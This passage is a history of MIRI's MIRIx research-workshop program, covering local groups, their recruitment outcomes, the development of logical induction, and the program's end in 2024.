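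By 2019 MIRI was advising groups not to think of research as studying first and contributing later. It told members to list what confused them, pick the question that interested them most, and sharpen it until they had a statement that was definitely true or false. They were to read papers when a question required it, spend less than half of their meetings, ideally less than a third, on existing material, and judge their progress by their own understanding rather than by outside measures. This was almost the reverse of Soares's 2014 guide, which began with textbooks. MIRI defended the new advice by saying that much of its own progress had come this way, and did not argue that newcomers had become better at producing new results.

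## What the groups did, and how the program ended

By March 2015, ten months after the offer, MIRIx had 14 active groups around the world, and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop, according to Muehlhauser in MIRI's review of 2014. Thirty-five people had participated fully in MIRI's own five workshops in 2013. Muehlhauser did not say how often the MIRIx groups met or how many people came back. A MIRIx workshop could be an afternoon with friends and a paper, so the 85 may include people who looked at the problems only briefly.

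The staff shortage that had held back recruiting in 2014 eased early in 2015. Besides James Cook, who looked after MIRIx, MIRI contracted Jesse Galef to help organize that summer's workshops, though it still wanted to hire more operations staff. Muehlhauser did not say how many MIRIx participants MIRI was paying for part-time research, or how much it paid them.

### Waterloo, Vancouver and Oxford

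Sam Eisenstat hoped to do some research at the Waterloo workshop of February 2015. One of the three papers he chose describes an agent that makes good decisions in many puzzle cases, using a large but finite amount of computation. Eisenstat wrote in his announcement, *MIRIxUW workshop* (2015), that nobody had a good reason to expect the agent's beliefs to be sensible in general. He wanted to find cases where similar agents go wrong, and then perhaps one where this agent does. He also thought that many of the conjectures in Demski's paper, another of the three, would be easy to prove or refute. He did not know how much background people had, so he planned to adjust the balance between reading and new ideas on the day.

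In the end the four participants spent most of the time reading a paper by Christiano, and Eisenstat decided that logic had to come first. They did reach the first paper. Eisenstat explained that agents closely related to the one in it are "dogmatic", meaning they are completely certain of some statements without a proof. This is a serious flaw because a reasoner using ordinary probability theory can never revise a probability of 0 or 1. He conjectured that the agent in the paper had the same flaw. Another participant noticed a connection between one of Christiano's definitions and quantum logic, which the group thought might be worth following up.

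Eisenstat had also found it hard to choose a date. One person could not come because of a ceremony that weekend, and another would not have had time to prepare if Eisenstat had held the workshop a week earlier. He decided that holding more workshops and posting notes from each was better than waiting for a weekend that suited everyone.

In Vancouver, the date was a bigger problem. In September 2014, Evan and Andrew McKnight proposed a workshop for October, and about half a dozen people said they were interested, most with conditions. McKnight suggested the weekend of 25 and 26 October. The only person who replied said it was the one weekend that month he almost certainly could not make. Four weeks after that weekend, McKnight announced an event "a bit smaller than a MIRIx" for the afternoon of 29 November, with room for about ten people. The topic was corrigibility, the problem of designing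 an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. People without the mathematics could come if they knew the non-mathematical side especially well. Quinn Maurmann, who had taught the Seattle workshop, had hoped to come but realized it was Thanksgiving weekend in the United States. On 1 January 2015, Evan wrote that he had seen more interest than he expected and would let people know if he had plans.

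The Oxford workshop had neither problem. Of the eight participants that FHI named, Christiano and Daniel Dewey had already attended MIRI's own workshops, and Katja Grace worked for MIRI. Others came from FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and a committee that campaigns for the control of military robots. MIRI did not need a program to find these people, so it evidently also used the MIRIx name for expert meetings, and the 85 participants may not all have been newcomers. FHI's notice is undated, but it calls the event a MIRIx workshop, so the event almost certainly did not take place before May 2014. It was probably held later that year, when MIRI was preparing its research agenda.

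### Whether the program found researchers

MIRI said it funded MIRIx partly to find people to invite to its own workshops and people to hire. Its list of workshop participants can be used to check whether it found people to invite, and helps in checking whether it found people to hire. The table shows six people from MIRIx groups whom MIRI later invited or employed, or both.

| Person | MIRIx group | First listed at a MIRI workshop | Later work for MIRI |
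|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | Los Angeles | 2013 | On the research staff by November 2017 |
| Scott Garrabrant | Los Angeles | May 2015 | Contractor in 2015, full-time researcher from December 2015 |
| Sam Eisenstat | Waterloo | May 2015 | Research fellow from April 2017 |
| Evan Lloyd | Los Angeles | May 2015 | None known |
| Quinn Maurmann | Seattle | May 2015 | None known |
| Alex Mennen | Los Angeles | July 2018 | Apparently a research intern in 2018 |

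MIRIx worked well as a way for MIRI to find people to invite to its own workshops. MIRI held the first of its 2015 introductory workshops on 4–6 May. Five of the nine participants, including Garrabrant, Lloyd and Eisenstat, did not work for MIRI. Maurmann attended the next workshop at the end of the month. A William Saunders had replied to Eisenstat's announcement in Waterloo and was probably the William who came to the workshop there. MIRI lists a William Saunders at a workshop in October 2016.

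The evidence on hiring is weaker. MIRI cannot credit the program with finding Demski, who had attended a MIRI workshop the year before the program began.

Garrabrant had never been to a MIRI workshop or contacted MIRI when he and Demski started the Los Angeles meetings. They held the first meeting a month before MIRI announced the program, so the offer of support did not prompt him to start. He had begun thinking about related questions by himself in 2013 and met Demski through the local LessWrong meetup. MIRI's support for the group probably helped them get to know the staff, and in August 2014 the two went to Berkeley to discuss logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. Demski already knew MIRI, though, so Garrabrant might well have made that visit without MIRIx.

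Eisenstat is the researcher MIRI is most likely to have found through the program. MIRI does not list him at any workshop before May 2015, three months after the one in Waterloo. He had copied Cook, who was helping MIRI run the program by March, into both his announcement and his report, and MIRI was then inviting people who showed promise in MIRIx groups. When MIRI (2017) announced his hiring, it mentioned his research in mathematical logic at Waterloo and his work at Google, but not how it had first met him. Eisenstat already knew the literature well enough to choose the papers for the Waterloo workshop and explain what was wrong with some of their ideas. If MIRIx brought him to MIRI's attention, it did so by giving him something to organize. MIRI announced his hiring together with that of Marcello Herreshoff, who had attended its first workshop in November 2012.

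### From the Los Angeles meetings to logical induction

Garrabrant's best-known result, logical induction, is a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. He described how it came about in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*. He and Demski had started the Los Angeles meetings largely to work on his proposal for correcting contradictory probabilities, but had abandoned it by the time they visited MIRI. Soon after the visit, he suggested a new project for the group, which he called the Benford test.

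Benford's law states that in many collections of numbers about 30.1% begin with the digit 1. (The exact proportion is log₁₀ 2.) The powers of 3 provably follow this law. The test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. It starts with 27, followed by 3²⁷, which is about 7.6 trillion. The third number is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. A reasoner that has to judge quickly whether a number far along the sequence begins with a 1 should give a probability close to 0.301. Strictly speaking the answer is simply yes or no, but 0.301 is a sensible guess for someone who cannot work it out. (The test assumes without proof that the numbers in this sequence also follow the law.)

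A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.301. The group wanted an algorithm that would find the right proportion by itself, for any series of statements whose truth or falsity looks random to every fast program. They tried for about six months and failed repeatedly. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that worked, but he called it "really hacky and ugly". He knew writing it up would be a chore, so he asked Muehlhauser for a summer job at MIRI to turn it into a paper. He became a contractor instead.

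The group's topic led to a publication, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper presented an algorithm that estimates a statement's probability by looking for a simple class of statements that contains it. The algorithm checks whether any short program can pick out members of the class that are true more or less often than the rest. If none can, the estimate is the proportion of true statements in the class. The method is too slow to be practical. Demski and Lloyd were among the seven authors, and according to MIRI (2016), Lloyd presented the paper at a conference on general AI as the representative of MIRIxLosAngeles.

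Another weakness of the algorithm was that its probabilities might never become consistent with one another. Demski's older method produced probabilities that became consistent in the limit, but it handled proportions badly. Garrabrant spent much of 2015 trying to get both consistency and good handling of proportions. In February 2016, when he was working at MIRI full time, he realized on his way to the office that a gambler could make money from either failure.

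*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, gave an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Each probability is treated as the price at which the reasoner must buy or sell a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner prices shares at 50 cents for a long series of statements of which only 30% are true, a gambler who sells it one share in each gains 20 cents per share on average. If it prices both a statement and its negation at 60 cents, a gambler who sells it one share of each collects $1.20 and has to pay out exactly $1. The algorithm is a logical inductor, which means that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that it often learns patterns in mathematics long before it could check the individual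 cases. For example, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, if there is no quick way to predict the digits. They also called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it uses computing power inefficiently and the proofs give little idea of how soon it becomes reliable.

The Los Angeles group therefore helped more with posing the problem than with solving it. The Benford test was one of the two requirements Garrabrant was trying to combine when he had the idea, and he had worked on it with the group for half a year. He took the decisive step at MIRI, where his colleague Jessica Taylor helped him prove the same day that suitable prices exist. This account is Garrabrant's, written later from memory, and he was unsure exactly when he had some of the early ideas. It suggests that the meetings were useful mainly because they gave two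 people who already cared about the problem a regular reason to work on it. MIRI paid for the food at those meetings, but the contract it gave Garrabrant in 2015 probably contributed more to the final result.

### The field guide and the last list of groups

In its 2019 guide for MIRIx groups, MIRI gave organizers much more practical advice than the original offer had. LaVictoire had advised starting with at least four people, but MIRI now recommended that an organizer first try doing research with just one or two others, because a larger group would find it harder to agree on a direction and a schedule. These founders should then invite three to six new people to a first large meeting and elect a president there. To avoid the trouble Vancouver had with dates, the founders should choose times that suited them and accept that other people would miss some meetings.

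MIRI also advised groups to distinguish between people who were welcome at a meeting and full members, and to let a few decision-makers turn people away without giving reasons. New members could start with a small task, such as reading a paper or giving a ten-minute talk, and later take charge of a meeting. The Los Angeles organizers had told people who felt under-qualified to come anyway, but MIRI now thought that an organizer too shy to exclude anyone could wreck the group.

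Much of the rest was about conversation. MIRI had found that research discussions went best when two people did most of the talking at any one time. One should try to convey an idea while the other tried to understand it by rephrasing it and asking questions. The second person should look for flaws only once the idea was clear.

MIRI also thought that people usually spent too little on food. In the guide, it told organizers to ask themselves what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking, mood and satisfaction would be worth. MIRI suggested that they consider spending that much on snacks, or asking MIRI to pay, and again named no upper limit.

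MIRI listed 15 groups on the last version of its program page. Five were in the United States, two in England, and one each in Australia, Canada, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. Muehlhauser had counted 14 active groups in March 2015, but the two figures are not really comparable because MIRI listed only names and contacts on the page, without saying which groups still met. The list included Los Angeles, Seattle and Vancouver, but not Waterloo. The contact for Vancouver was Evan Gaensbauer, apparently the Evan of the 2014 thread.

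### The end of MIRIx in 2024

MIRI added a notice to the top of the page that it had discontinued MIRIx as of 2024, and thanked past organizers and participants. It did not give a reason or specify the month.

MIRI had changed its priorities by then. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a new line of research that involved much more engineering, which it later judged to have largely failed. It continued to support its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the kind of mathematical problems that MIRIx groups had studied, but did not try to expand the team in 2021 and 2022. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and the seriousness with which the public and politicians took the danger after the release of ChatGPT had encouraged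 it. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the organization's new top priority.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided to part ways. Garrabrant and Demski were among those who left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and would mostly continue the same research. Eisenstat stayed, and was still listed on MIRI's *Team* page in 2026.

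MIRI's notice did not say that it ended MIRIx because of the new strategy, and MIRI did not mention MIRIx when it announced the strategy or the team's departure. The strategy may still have been the reason, since a program for recruiting mathematicians was of little use to an organization that had lost hope in that kind of mathematics and was parting with the team that did it. The groups may also have stopped meeting before 2024, in which case MIRI closed a program that hardly anyone was using.

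Some readers of these announcements thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. If so, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is too hard, and more people should try from different starting points. MIRI had made nearly the same argument for MIRIx groups in 2019. Another reader asked why an organization that wanted to halt AI development would not fund the research that people were supposed to do during the halt. Someone replied in MIRI's defense that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular.

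MIRI has since looked for new staff through a paid fellowship. In December 2025, *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications for an eight-week research fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, to take place between February and August 2026. As with MIRIx, one of its main goals was to find people to hire full time. But fellows would receive $1,200 a week, or $9,600 in all, for working 40 hours a week under the team's guidance. They would spend the first week together in Berkeley, with flights and housing paid, and could do the rest from home. MIRI wanted people who already had experience in research or policy. Suggested projects included detecting AI training on monitored chips and studying the US president's legal powers to halt AI development.
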